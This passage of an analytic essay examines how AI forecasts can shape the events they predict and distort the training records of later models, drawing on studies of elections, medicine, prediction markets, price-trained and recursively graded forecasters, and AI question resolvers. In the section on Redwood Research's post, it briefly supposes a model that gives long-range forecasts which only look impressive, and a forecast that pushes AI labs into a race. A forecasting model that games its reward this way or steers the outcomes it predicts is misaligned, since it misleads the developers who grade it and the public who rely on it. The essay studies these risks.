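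This answers Morgenstern, but Perdomo then shows that the answer is worth little. Suppose that an event's chance is always 1 percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and 1 point below it otherwise. Then no single forecast can match the event's chance. But a forecaster can publish 50% half of the time and very slightly more than 50% the other half. The first forecast is 1 point too low and the second is 1 point too high, so the errors cancel. The two forecasts are so close together that no test that varies smoothly with the forecast can distinguish them.

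This forecaster passes every such test. Its Brier score is also about 0.25, and its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If it had published 0% every time, the events would have happened 1% of the time and its score would have been 0.01.

The example is artificial, since its events do almost exactly what the forecast says. But a reader of the record would see a modest, well-calibrated forecaster and wrongly conclude that the events were unpredictable. Comparing the forecaster with rivals on the same outcomes wouldn't correct this mistake. Perdomo proves that a forecaster that passes the right tests does at least about as well as any rival from a chosen set, if everyone is scored on the outcomes that its own forecasts produced. The record doesn't include the different outcomes that the rivals' forecasts would have produced.

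The practical danger for a successor, as for a person using the same record, is trusting the predecessor's forecasts just as much on questions that no forecast can influence. Suppose half of the predecessor's bold forecasts had been 10% instead of 90%, so that its errors averaged zero. Suppose also that its forecasts in the record miss the events' chances by 8 points, while the successor's own estimates typically miss by 20. Applied to the record, the weighting rule M / (A + M) from the previous section gives the predecessor's forecasts a weight of 0.86. On questions without influence, the same forecasts miss by 40 points, and the right weight is 0.2. A successor that uses 0.86 there adds about 0.12 to its expected Brier score, three times as much as if it had ignored the forecasts.

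### Evidence from elections

The models do not determine how large α is in real life. Election forecasts have received the most attention. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes ran two experiments on them in *Projecting Confidence* (2020). In the first, 4,151 members of a survey panel read about an invented Senate race. Some saw their preferred candidate's expected share of the vote, some saw the candidate's chance of winning, and others saw both. With typical polls, an expected share of 55% corresponds to an 87% chance of winning. Participants who saw 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, and those who saw 87% expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

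The second experiment tested behavior by having 1,171 people play a game over five rounds. They gained $2 if their team won an election and lost $2 if it didn't, and voting for the team cost $1. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a forecast that the researchers had set at random. Forecasting a win probability 20 points above even odds lowered voting by 3.4%, and forecasting one 40 points above lowered it by 6.9% (95% interval 3.6 to 10.2%). Changing the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

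This is a real effect on behavior, but it was found in a game with small stakes. It also doesn't show that forecasts make the outcomes they predict less likely, as Chan's reversion model describes. That would require the leader's supporters to stay home more than the other side's, and the game showed no clear difference between players told they were ahead and players told they were behind.

Critics quickly objected, and Gelman (2020) reviews the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, said that people in the first experiment were underconfident, not overconfident. His objection has some support, since participants who saw an 87% chance reported a chance of only 69.9%. But the same people expected a landslide, and Gelman sides with the researchers on how people perceived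 the forecasts.

Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found no significant effect of forecasts on voting intentions in studies of 854 people in total (p = 0.13). Urminsky also argues that any effect on elections is self-limiting, because the forecast in a close race is near 50% and misleads few people, while in a lopsided race a very large number of people would have to stay home to change the winner. Gelman considers the null result too noisy to be conclusive and says he doesn't know whether forecasts can swing an election.

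Evidence from real votes is stronger, but it concerns exit polls rather than forecasts. Westwood and colleagues cite a study that used a voting reform as a natural experiment in French overseas territories. Turnout was 12 percentage points lower when these territories voted after exit polls were released. Exit polls report votes already cast, so they should discourage voters more than forecasts would.

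On the night of the 2018 elections to the US House of Representatives, FiveThirtyEight's live model mistakenly put the Republicans' chance of winning at 60%, based on partial counts. The price of a Republican win on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Traders may have misread the same early counts, but few other events that evening could explain the timing. The forecast apparently moved prices and other people's expectations, but it couldn't have changed many votes because most people had already voted.

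*Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses a paper by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to show from results alone which forecasters are good. Separating a forecaster's skill from the forecast's influence on the result would take even more data, so studying more election records won't solve the problem soon.

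### Accurate and harmful predictions in medicine

Doctors act on predictions much more directly than voters do. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumors because they have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

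Suppose, for illustration, that the two groups are the same size and that, when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growth group and 50% of the fast-growth group survive six months. Without treatment, survival in the fast-growth group drops to 30%. Hospitals often grade such models by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Under the new policy, the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The model looks better because the patients it predicted would do badly now do much worse.

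Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that such cases didn't require extreme treatment effects. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated on data from both before and after its use, it didn't change anyone's outcome and was useless for choosing treatments. In the invented example, the model would still give the fast-growth group a 50% chance of survival when only 30% now survive. A calibration check of the old predictions would therefore reveal a problem that the AUC doesn't show, at least until someone retrains the model on the new data.

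This work consists of proofs, simulations and a made-up case, and doesn't measure harm to actual patients. But the practice it describes is real. Doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, gives two hospital examples in which predictions affect outcomes in opposite directions. A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in the hospital can lead to follow-up care that prevents the return, which makes the prediction look wrong.

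### Prediction markets and AI forecasts

AI forecasters already trade on prediction markets, and newspapers quote the prices, so markets are one plausible way for an AI forecast to influence the event it predicts. The *Wall Street Journal*'s publisher now has a data agreement with Polymarket, a large prediction market, and CNN, CNBC and Fox have similar agreements with Polymarket's competitors.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, measured part of this route. They linked 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 news articles and found 44,976 occasions when one-sided trading moved a market's price by at least five percentage points. In the following days, news articles cited that market's odds about 33% more often than at comparable times. A market's existing prominence predicted citations much better than the size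 of the move did.

Ibrahim and Zaki also divided the typical cost of a five-point move by the share of moves that got cited. The result was $0.7 million to $1.0 million for both obscure and famous markets, since obscure markets are cheap to move but journalists rarely quote them. This isn't the price of a news story, because the same piece of news could have caused both the trading and the articles. They don't claim that anyone manipulated a market, and they didn't track whether readers of the articles did anything that changed the event.

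Nechepurenko argues in *Price as Focal Point* (2026) that the next step happens mainly through donors, party leaders and journalists, because evidence of direct effects on voters is mixed. These people can infer from a price what others probably believe, which matters to anyone deciding whether to abandon a candidate. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the market's probability that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% within about a day. Biden withdrew in July. Nechepurenko doesn't claim that the market caused this, and there is no obvious way to find out whether it did, because everyone involved had also seen the debate.

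Nechepurenko expects lasting price changes to have more influence than brief ones. The debate raised Trump's price by 11 cents on the dollar, but only 2 cents of that rise remained four hours later. A rise of similar size after the attempt on Trump's life in July lasted. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper scores the price changes with its own formula and doesn't measure how donors or politicians responded.

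According to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions*, the US federal regulator of prediction markets warned that their odds could affect fundraising, voters' preferences and turnout. An appeals court declined to block election betting on Kalshi because the regulator had too little concrete evidence at that stage, but said better evidence could change the analysis.

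Unlike ordinary forecasts, bets also give people a financial motive to try to change the outcome or how others report it. Fortune (2026) reports that gamblers made death threats against a journalist who was covering an Iranian missile attack on Israel.

None of these studies measured the effect of an AI system's forecast on an event. They make such an effect plausible, particularly where a few people make the decision and watch the odds, but they don't give a value of α for any real question, let alone one as high as 0.8.

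### A forecast that starts a race

The consequences could be much worse than a bank takeover. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Arun imagines several AI laboratories that informally agree to use a forecasting system to coordinate their release schedules. They ask it whether their competitors will stay cautious for the next six months, and it forecasts that most will speed up. Each laboratory decides that slowing down alone is too risky, so it speeds up too, and the forecast comes true largely because the laboratories read it.

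If every laboratory does what it expects the others to do, a confident forecast that they will race comes true, and so does a confident forecast that they will be cautious. This resembles the case in which the curve meets the diagonal more than once. Both forecasts get a perfect Brier score of 0. The score does not favor the safer one, so either would appear in a successor's training data as an excellent forecast.

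The story is hypothetical and assumes that every laboratory believes the system. Real laboratories have their own information about competitors and might discount a forecast they know the others are reading. But a long record of being right would be a good reason to believe the system. It could earn that record on questions whose outcomes it couldn't influence, and the resulting trust could let it influence the outcome in this case.

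### Where influence is close to zero

A forecast can change its outcome only if someone sees it, can affect the event and would act differently because of the forecast. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction. A hurricane forecast doesn't affect the storm's path, but it does affect how many people the storm kills, because a good forecast gets people to leave. Similarly, a forecast of inflation for a month that has already ended can't affect the prices people paid that month, but a forecast of next year's inflation might push prices up by leading people to buy early.

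Most benchmark questions probably belong in the low-influence group too, even when they concern politics or business. Hardly anyone who could affect the events will read a particular model's forecast on ForecastBench, so influence probably does little to explain why AI systems and superforecasters have close scores on that test.

Newspapers and traders repeat some forecasts far more than others, so those forecasts appear more often in the ordinary web text used to train a successor. Repetition also increases the number of people who might act on a forecast, so the records that appear most often in the training text may be the ones that the forecasts' own influence has distorted most.

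## When the recorded outcome is itself a forecast or a model's verdict

The bank's board accepted an offer in May, and a reporter could confirm that without looking at any forecast. Training labels, the answers that training treats as correct, don't always come from events confirmed this way. Because waiting for events takes time and checking them by hand costs money, developers can instead use a market price, the model's own later forecast, or another model's reading of the news. Each of these can lead training to treat forecasters' opinions as facts.

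### Market prices as labels

In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small language models to match prices on Polymarket. Levy took the site's 512 most traded yes-or-no questions and had a model with internet access summarize the news on each. The market price served as the correct answer, so a price of 62 cents meant the right forecast was 62%.

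Levy trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. With m as the market price and f as the model's forecast, the reward was

m ln f + (1 − m) ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f equals m. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Each model saw each question only once, and the last 128 served as the test.

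| Model | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without this training | −0.62 | |

Even the smallest model finished closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the same summaries. But Claude was a weak baseline, doing only slightly better than forecasting 50% every time, which scores ln 0.5, or −0.693, whatever the prices are. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did. A few summaries contained the market price, but Levy calculates that this could change the gap by at most 0.039.

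These scores measure agreement with the market. Levy didn't compare the forecasts with what happened, so the result doesn't show that the small model predicts events better than Claude.

Levy chose prices because a single outcome is a noisy label. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. The correct forecast is 1/6, but the outcome can only be yes or no. Five times out of six it is no, and then a forecast of 0% has a squared error of 0, while the correct forecast has an error of 0.028. When the die does land on six, the correct forecast has the smaller error, 0.694 against 1. Over many rolls, the correct forecast has the lower average error, 0.139 against 0.167. But it takes about 80 rolls for that difference to reach twice its standard error, and a particular bank gets only one takeover vote. If the label were 1/6 itself, a single example would be enough to show which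 forecast is better.

Levy also tested the effect of noise on math problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model got a reward for coming close to the answer. For another, Levy replaced each answer with 0 or 100 at random, using the answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. A third got a reward only for formatting its answers correctly. The model with exact labels ended up getting about 75% of the problems right. The one with noisy labels got 65%, apparently worse than the one with no useful labels, which got 67.5%.

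A flaw in the training method weakens this result, as Levy acknowledged in a note in October 2026. The method compares the rewards for several answers to the same question and divides the differences by their standard deviation. In the die example, a forecast of 0% scores better than the correct forecast five times out of six, but only by 0.028. The correct forecast scores better by 0.306 the other time, so its average reward is higher. If those are the only two answers, the division makes the two margins equal, and training then favors 0% because it scores better more often. Other researchers have shown that leaving out the division improves calibration.

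Levy's attempt to train models on real outcomes, using questions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, failed in a different way. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. The flaw should make models overconfident, so it may not fully explain this result.

Outcomes may therefore be better labels than Levy's experiments suggest. Their noise also averages out over many questions, while a systematic error in prices does not. If a market priced a fair die's chance of landing on six at 25%, a model trained on the price would learn to forecast 25%. A model that correctly forecast 17% would score worse, because it would be judged against the price.

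The error in Polymarket's prices is hard to measure. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) calculated returns on 561 million purchases in resolved markets. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, although the 95% interval includes zero. At that rate, contracts priced at 5 cents would pay off about 4% of the time. But with every event weighted equally, regardless of how much money people bet on it, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar. Either way, the average error at a price of 5 cents is about one percentage point or less, which is small compared with the errors of most forecasters.

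### How much of the price comes from AI

Suppose the bank takeover has a 50% chance, human traders would price it correctly, and the predecessor forecasts 80%. AI systems with the same forecast trade until the price has moved 40% of the way from 50% to 80%, which puts it at 62%. Measured against that price, the predecessor's forecast is off by 18 points instead of 30, and its squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.032. A successor trained on the price learns a number that is 12 points too high. The arithmetic is the same as in Chan's drift model, but here the trading changes only the label and leaves the chance of a takeover at 50%.

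Nobody appears to have measured what share of prediction-market trading is done by language models. The nearest figures cover automated trading of every kind. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) counts a wallet, or trading account, as automated if it placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. About 0.5% of wallets met this test. They made 63% of the trades but accounted for 28% of the money, and for 16% in markets with more than a week left to run. The test misses slow programs, such as an AI agent that reads the news and trades once a day, and many of the fast programs it catches may not use language models.

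Automated traders don't necessarily push prices toward their own forecasts, either. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino report that the business professor Joshua Della Vedova found bots weren't better at predicting outcomes. They did well because they got into markets earlier and at better prices.

Still, the automated share of the money rose from about 16% in September 2025, shortly before Levy collected the prices, to about 29% in July 2026. Language models are also getting easier access to these markets. *Prediction Arena* describes agents that trade real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, and Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the investing app Public now lets customers' AI agents trade on real-world events.

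Simulations give some idea of how a market full of language models would behave. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten language-model traders bet on the same questions. They were all right or all wrong together more often than they would have been with independent errors, so their price contained less information than ten separate opinions would. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a more favorable result from a simulated market for a single asset, where the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced other traders. But those traders supplied only noise, and replacing them is a much easier test than replacing well-informed people.

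Real markets can correct bad prices. If AI traders push the bank's price to 62% and that is too high, better-informed people can profit by betting against them, and the market eventually pays out on the actual outcome. This protection depends on those people continuing to trade and on someone settling the market correctly.

### Grading a forecast with a later one

Some questions, such as whether respiratory infections will halve by 2040, will not have an outcome for years. To train on them sooner, a developer could grade a model's forecasts against the same model's later forecasts.

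Arun, whose post for Redwood Research includes the story about racing laboratories, proposes this for models that care only about rewards they will receive soon. Such a model may put real effort into one-month forecasts, which its developer can check quickly, but give three-month forecasts that merely look impressive. Arun's solution, recursive forecasting, breaks the long forecast into short ones. In the example, it is August and the election is in November. The percentages below are invented:

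| Date | Question to the model | Forecast | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 7 | What will you forecast on September 7? | 60% | 70%, its September forecast |
| September 7 | What will you forecast on October 7? | 70% | 80%, its October forecast |
| October 7 | Will the candidate win? | 80% | The election result |

This resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that moves each estimate toward the next one. If V is the current estimate, V′ the next and η the step size, the new estimate is

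V + η(V′ − V).

With η = 0.1 and a win for the candidate, the three forecasts become 61%, 71% and 82%. Only the October forecast has moved toward the result itself. If training repeats this update, the result next affects the September forecast and then the August one. Arun puts less weight on this training than on the incentive. A model that understands the scheme should realize that its best strategy is to forecast the real result from the start.

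That incentive exists only if the last step uses the real result. Otherwise, a model could forecast 90% every month, or 10% every month, and show no error, because the monthly comparisons only measure whether the forecasts agree with each other.

Even with a real result at the end, a later forecast can hide most of an earlier one's error. Suppose a model has a slight preference for optimistic answers. If it expects the next value in the chain to be q, it chooses the forecast f that maximizes

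−(f − q)² + bf,

where b is the strength of the preference. The best choice is q + b/2. With b = 0.04, the October forecast is 2 points too high, the September forecast 4 and the August forecast 6. Yet the September forecast makes the August one look only 2 points too high.

Arun expects training to correct this kind of bias, because every step has an error to penalize. The post proposes this without testing it, so it is unclear how well the correction would work. Under the same assumptions, a forecast for 2040 with one step a year would start out 28 points too high, and the real result would come too late to help correct it.

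### When language models resolve the questions

Someone also has to record the election result. On the largest prediction markets, people still have a major role. Kalshi's staff settle its questions. On Polymarket, a proposed answer stands unless somebody disputes it, and disputes go to a vote. But language models can do the job much more cheaply, and several groups have measured how often the models get it wrong.

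FutureSearch had the lowest measured error rate. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had three Gemini 3 Pro agents resolve 1,499 questions by searching the web. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion when the agents disagreed. An expert then checked 100 of the questions by hand and found four errors: one wrong "yes", one wrong "no", and two questions with no valid answer. The researchers estimated the error rate at 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 9.8%.

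*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports much worse results with weaker models. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same search results for 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. Their best combined vote was right 83.4% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 59% of the time. The models were right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58% of the 50 questions about companies, the category closest to the bank takeover. Kota also cites a test by Chainlink Labs in which GPT-4o correctly resolved 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions.

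Adding more models helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The correlations between the models' errors averaged about 0.6. By a standard formula, N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so Kota's three models were worth about 1.4. They agreed unanimously on 978 questions and were wrong on 114 of those. Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to about 76%.

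The direction of errors in the recorded outcomes matters as much as their number. Random errors usually make a good forecaster look worse, but errors that lean toward what forecasters expected make the forecaster look better. A later model trained on that record will then trust the forecasts too much.

Models seem to lean toward "no" when they can't find evidence. Kota describes four wrong resolutions in detail, and in all four the models answered "no" when the event had happened. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index had risen above a certain level. The search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models sensibly refused to count these as evidence, but treated the lack of other evidence as proof that the index hadn't reached the level. FutureSearch's Gemini agents made a similar mistake on a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related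 names to its sanctions list.

Kota chose those cases as illustrations, so they don't give a rate. FutureSearch's two wrong yes-or-no answers went in opposite directions. Levy's thesis also contains a mistake of the other kind, in which the summarizing model concluded that a market on whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by a given date must have resolved "yes", although "yes" was priced at 0.6 cents.

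If models do tend to miss obscure events, their verdicts will often match forecasts that gave those events low probabilities. Suppose a predecessor gives each of 100 obscure events a 5% chance, and 15 of them happen. Its true Brier score is 0.1375. A resolver that misses ten of the 15 is still right on 90% of the questions, but it records only five events as having happened, so the predecessor's score falls to 0.0475 and its calibration looks perfect.

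No study found so far has checked whether wrong resolutions favor the earlier forecasts. A researcher could easily do this with the roughly 197 errors made by Kota's best system, which can be identified from Kalshi's own answers. The researcher could look up the market price on each of those questions a week before it closed and count how often traders had expected the system's wrong answer. The comparison would also need the questions the system got right, because traders usually expect the more common answer.

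FutureSearch's results raise a more specific concern, because Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. Suppose Gemini gave an event a 10% chance, GPT-5 gave it 50%, and the event happened but the resolver recorded a "no". That error would lower Gemini's squared error by 0.8 and leave GPT-5's unchanged. About 1.9% of all resolutions would need to contain this kind of error to explain the whole gap. The expert found only one false "no" of any kind in 100 questions, so shared errors probably explain little of Gemini's lead.

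### The fuel gauge

Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone uses a source to confirm its own reliability. In "Reliabilism Leveled" (2000), Jonathan Vogel imagined Roxanne, a driver who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and then counts this as a case in which the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has never checked the tank in any other way, so she could have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge.

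Vogel was criticizing reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge happens to work, the theory implies that she knows how full the tank is each time she reads it, and it is then hard to explain why she can't also know that the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in "Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge" (2002) that the same problem affects any theory in which a source can provide knowledge before anyone knows the source is reliable.

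Levy's experiment differs from Roxanne's test because the Qwen models hadn't traded on Polymarket, so its prices didn't depend on their forecasts. The prices might be wrong, but the models could fail to match them, and before training they did. Price labels come closer to Roxanne's test as trades by the forecaster, or by systems that copy it, have more influence on the price. If such trades moved the price all the way to the forecast, the measured error would be zero whatever the event's real chance.

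Recursive forecasting has the same structure as Roxanne's case if it leaves out the real result, because one model then supplies both the forecasts and the labels. It can still reveal inconsistency, just as Roxanne would notice if her gauge jumped from full to empty while the car was parked, but it can't reveal a consistent error. The election result in November provides an independent check. Until then, good monthly grades show only that the model predicts its own forecasts well.

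With automated resolution, whether the recorded outcome is independent of the forecast depends on what the resolver reads. A model that finds a report of the board's vote has checked what happened, even if the same model made the forecast. FutureSearch's agents searched in January 2026, after the events in question, so they could usually look for such reports. The record stops being an independent check when a resolver finds no report and relies on its own expectations or on somebody's forecast. If it found only articles repeating the predecessor's 80% forecast and recorded a takeover because of them, the forecast would be scored against itself, whatever the board had decided.

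## How a successor anchors on earlier forecasts

Articles that repeat an old forecast can mislead a model when it makes a new forecast, as well as when it records an outcome. A successor asked in 2028 whether respiratory infections will halve by 2040 may find both earlier AI forecasts, 7% and 8.8%. If it answers 8%, that number could come from its own research, or it could be a forecast echo, an earlier forecast that reappears in a later one and looks like independent agreement.

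### Memory and retrieval

When a successor retrieves an old forecast, it usually gets the date, the source and some of the reasoning too. Its memory from training is less dependable. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, asked models about 100 past events on Kalshi, all from before the models' training ended. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognize events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was false. These questions were about outcomes, and an exact probability from an article is probably harder to remember.

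Still, memory can affect forecasts a great deal. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 Manifold questions. The large commercial models appeared 35.8% better than the small ones, but only 8.9% better on questions that resolved after every model's training had ended. Much of the original gap probably came from outcomes that were already in the large models' training data.

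A successor anchors on an earlier forecast when it gives that number more weight than the information behind it deserves. Using an old forecast often makes sense, because the earlier forecaster may have found an article that has since disappeared or may be better at judging such questions. But an old forecast is less useful once there is newer evidence, and it adds little if the successor has read everything the earlier forecaster relied on and can judge it equally well.

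### Counting the same news twice

Suppose a predecessor starts with a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that a bank will agree to a takeover. A newspaper then reports that the bank has hired advisers to arrange a sale. If such a report is four times as likely when a takeover is coming as when it isn't, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, so the predecessor publishes a forecast of 80% (4 to 1).

The successor also starts at 50%, reads the same report and reaches 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. It then finds the predecessor's forecast, treats it as separate evidence and multiplies the odds by four again. That gives 16 to 1, or 94%, although the only evidence is one newspaper report. If 80% was right, the mistake adds about 0.02 to the successor's expected Brier score.

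The same multiplication would be correct if the predecessor had relied on different evidence:

| What the predecessor had read | Its forecast | Correct forecast for the successor | Successor's forecast if it multiplies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same report | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| The same report and a leaked letter that doubles the odds | 89% | 89% | 97% |
| Only a different, equally strong and independent report | 80% | 94% | 94% |

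The top and bottom rows show the same published forecast, so the number alone doesn't determine whether the successor should answer 80% or 94%. That also depends on what the predecessor had read. Some forecast records include the reasoning, but a news article may quote only the 80%.

One possible correction is to give every piece of evidence less weight. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested this on the results of an AI agent's web searches. A language model rated how typical each result would be if the event happened and if it didn't, and the ratings gave each result a weight λ. The new forecast was then

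log odds after = log odds before + α × (sum of the λs).

At α = 1, every result counts in full. In the takeover example, α = 0.5 would make two copies of the same report count as one. On 80 questions, the best α was at most 0.35 in every version of the method. This suggests that the search results overlapped heavily, although poor ratings would also favor a low α, and Murphy chose the best values on the same questions used for scoring. The best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, less than the 70.4 scored by an agent that revised its own probability as it read.

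### What ten forecasts are worth

A successor may find many old forecasts on the same question. Suppose n forecasts have errors with the same variance V, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

V × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent forecasts would have variance V/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts,

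m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the formula behind the value of Kota's three resolvers. Ten forecasts with ρ = 0.9 are worth 10/9.1, or about 1.1. A thousand of them would be worth hardly any more, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

Correlations that high can arise even when everyone uses old forecasts sensibly. In the earlier example, the successor's own estimates missed by 20 points, the predecessor's forecasts missed by 10, and the best weight for the predecessor's forecast was 0.8. The successor's new forecast then misses by about 9 points, but its errors have a correlation of 0.89 with the predecessor's. Someone who averages the two published forecasts gets an error variance of 0.0085, slightly worse than the 0.008 from the successor's forecast alone. If they believed the two were independent, they would expect that combining them could reduce the variance to about 0.0044.

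### How similar the models' errors are

Models also make similar errors without seeing each other's forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and subtracted the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro says the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasts, but the formula above gives 1.2.

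Both figures probably exaggerate how much the models share mistakes. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters independently miss that chance by about 10 points each. Both errors are close to −0.5 when an event happens and close to 0.5 when it doesn't, so their correlation is 0.96 even though the forecasters' mistakes are unrelated. Double counting depends on the correlation between misses of the true chance, which nobody can observe. Spiro notes that the errors of human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but this range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

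The evidence is clearer for one shared mistake. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts still leaves an overestimate of about 11 points, and a correlation doesn't measure this kind of constant error.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic compared newer models on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a fine-tuned open model differed more. The researchers then looked for the best combination of five forecasts, using a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it ranked third in accuracy on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1,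 so each could largely replace the other.

Disagreement between forecasts is useful when they are averaged. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. If two models give 70% and 90% to an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. Their average forecast, 80%, has a squared error of 0.04, which is 0.01 lower because the models disagree. If the less accurate model had copied the other, its own error would have been smaller, but averaging the two forecasts would not have reduced the error any further.

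Aitchison and colleagues measured how similar the forecasts were, but good forecasters also agree when they are both right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They often did, and more accurate models did so more often. If forecasts follow the same pattern, predecessors and successors will agree more as models improve, even without copying.

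The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that models given separate evidence avoided herding and made more substantial revisions than models all given the same evidence. Discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models, but not in groups of copies of the same model.

Earlier models' forecasts could also influence human forecasters, whose published median would then look like an independent check. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human crowd moved toward the models' forecasts, but its movement toward the eventual outcome explained the shift (p = 0.36 for any further influence). The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The models also made their forecasts in 2025, so these are only a proxy for any AI advice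 people might have received while the questions were open.

### Models that see a price or a crowd forecast

In an early experiment of this kind, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast on questions from a forecasting tournament (*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, 2024). Both models became more accurate, but averaging human and model forecasts was more accurate still. These models are now very old, and the tournament had only 31 questions.

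Yang and colleagues gave newer models the current Kalshi prices and a set of news sources. On a sample of 100 events, the models did best with both. With prices alone, they did only slightly worse on average, but their accuracy varied more. Most models stayed close to the price. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed it particularly closely, while Llama 4 Scout often gave less extreme forecasts even when the price was near 0 or 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 also avoided extreme forecasts, though it sometimes forecast slightly above the price when the price was 50 to 60%.

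A model that double counts should instead end up more extreme than the price, because it reads news that the market has already absorbed and treats the price as separate evidence. This result is therefore weak evidence against double counting in prompts. The comparison with prices covers only markets that resolved yes, and it can't distinguish a model that copied the price from one that reached a similar number independently. A general habit of hedging could also hide double counting.

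Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, separated the effects of prices and research more clearly. They tested their system on 76 ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, and blocked it from finding prices unless they supplied them:

| Information used | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Model with neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Model with price only | 0.103 |
| The price itself, with no model | 0.096 |
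| Model with search only | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

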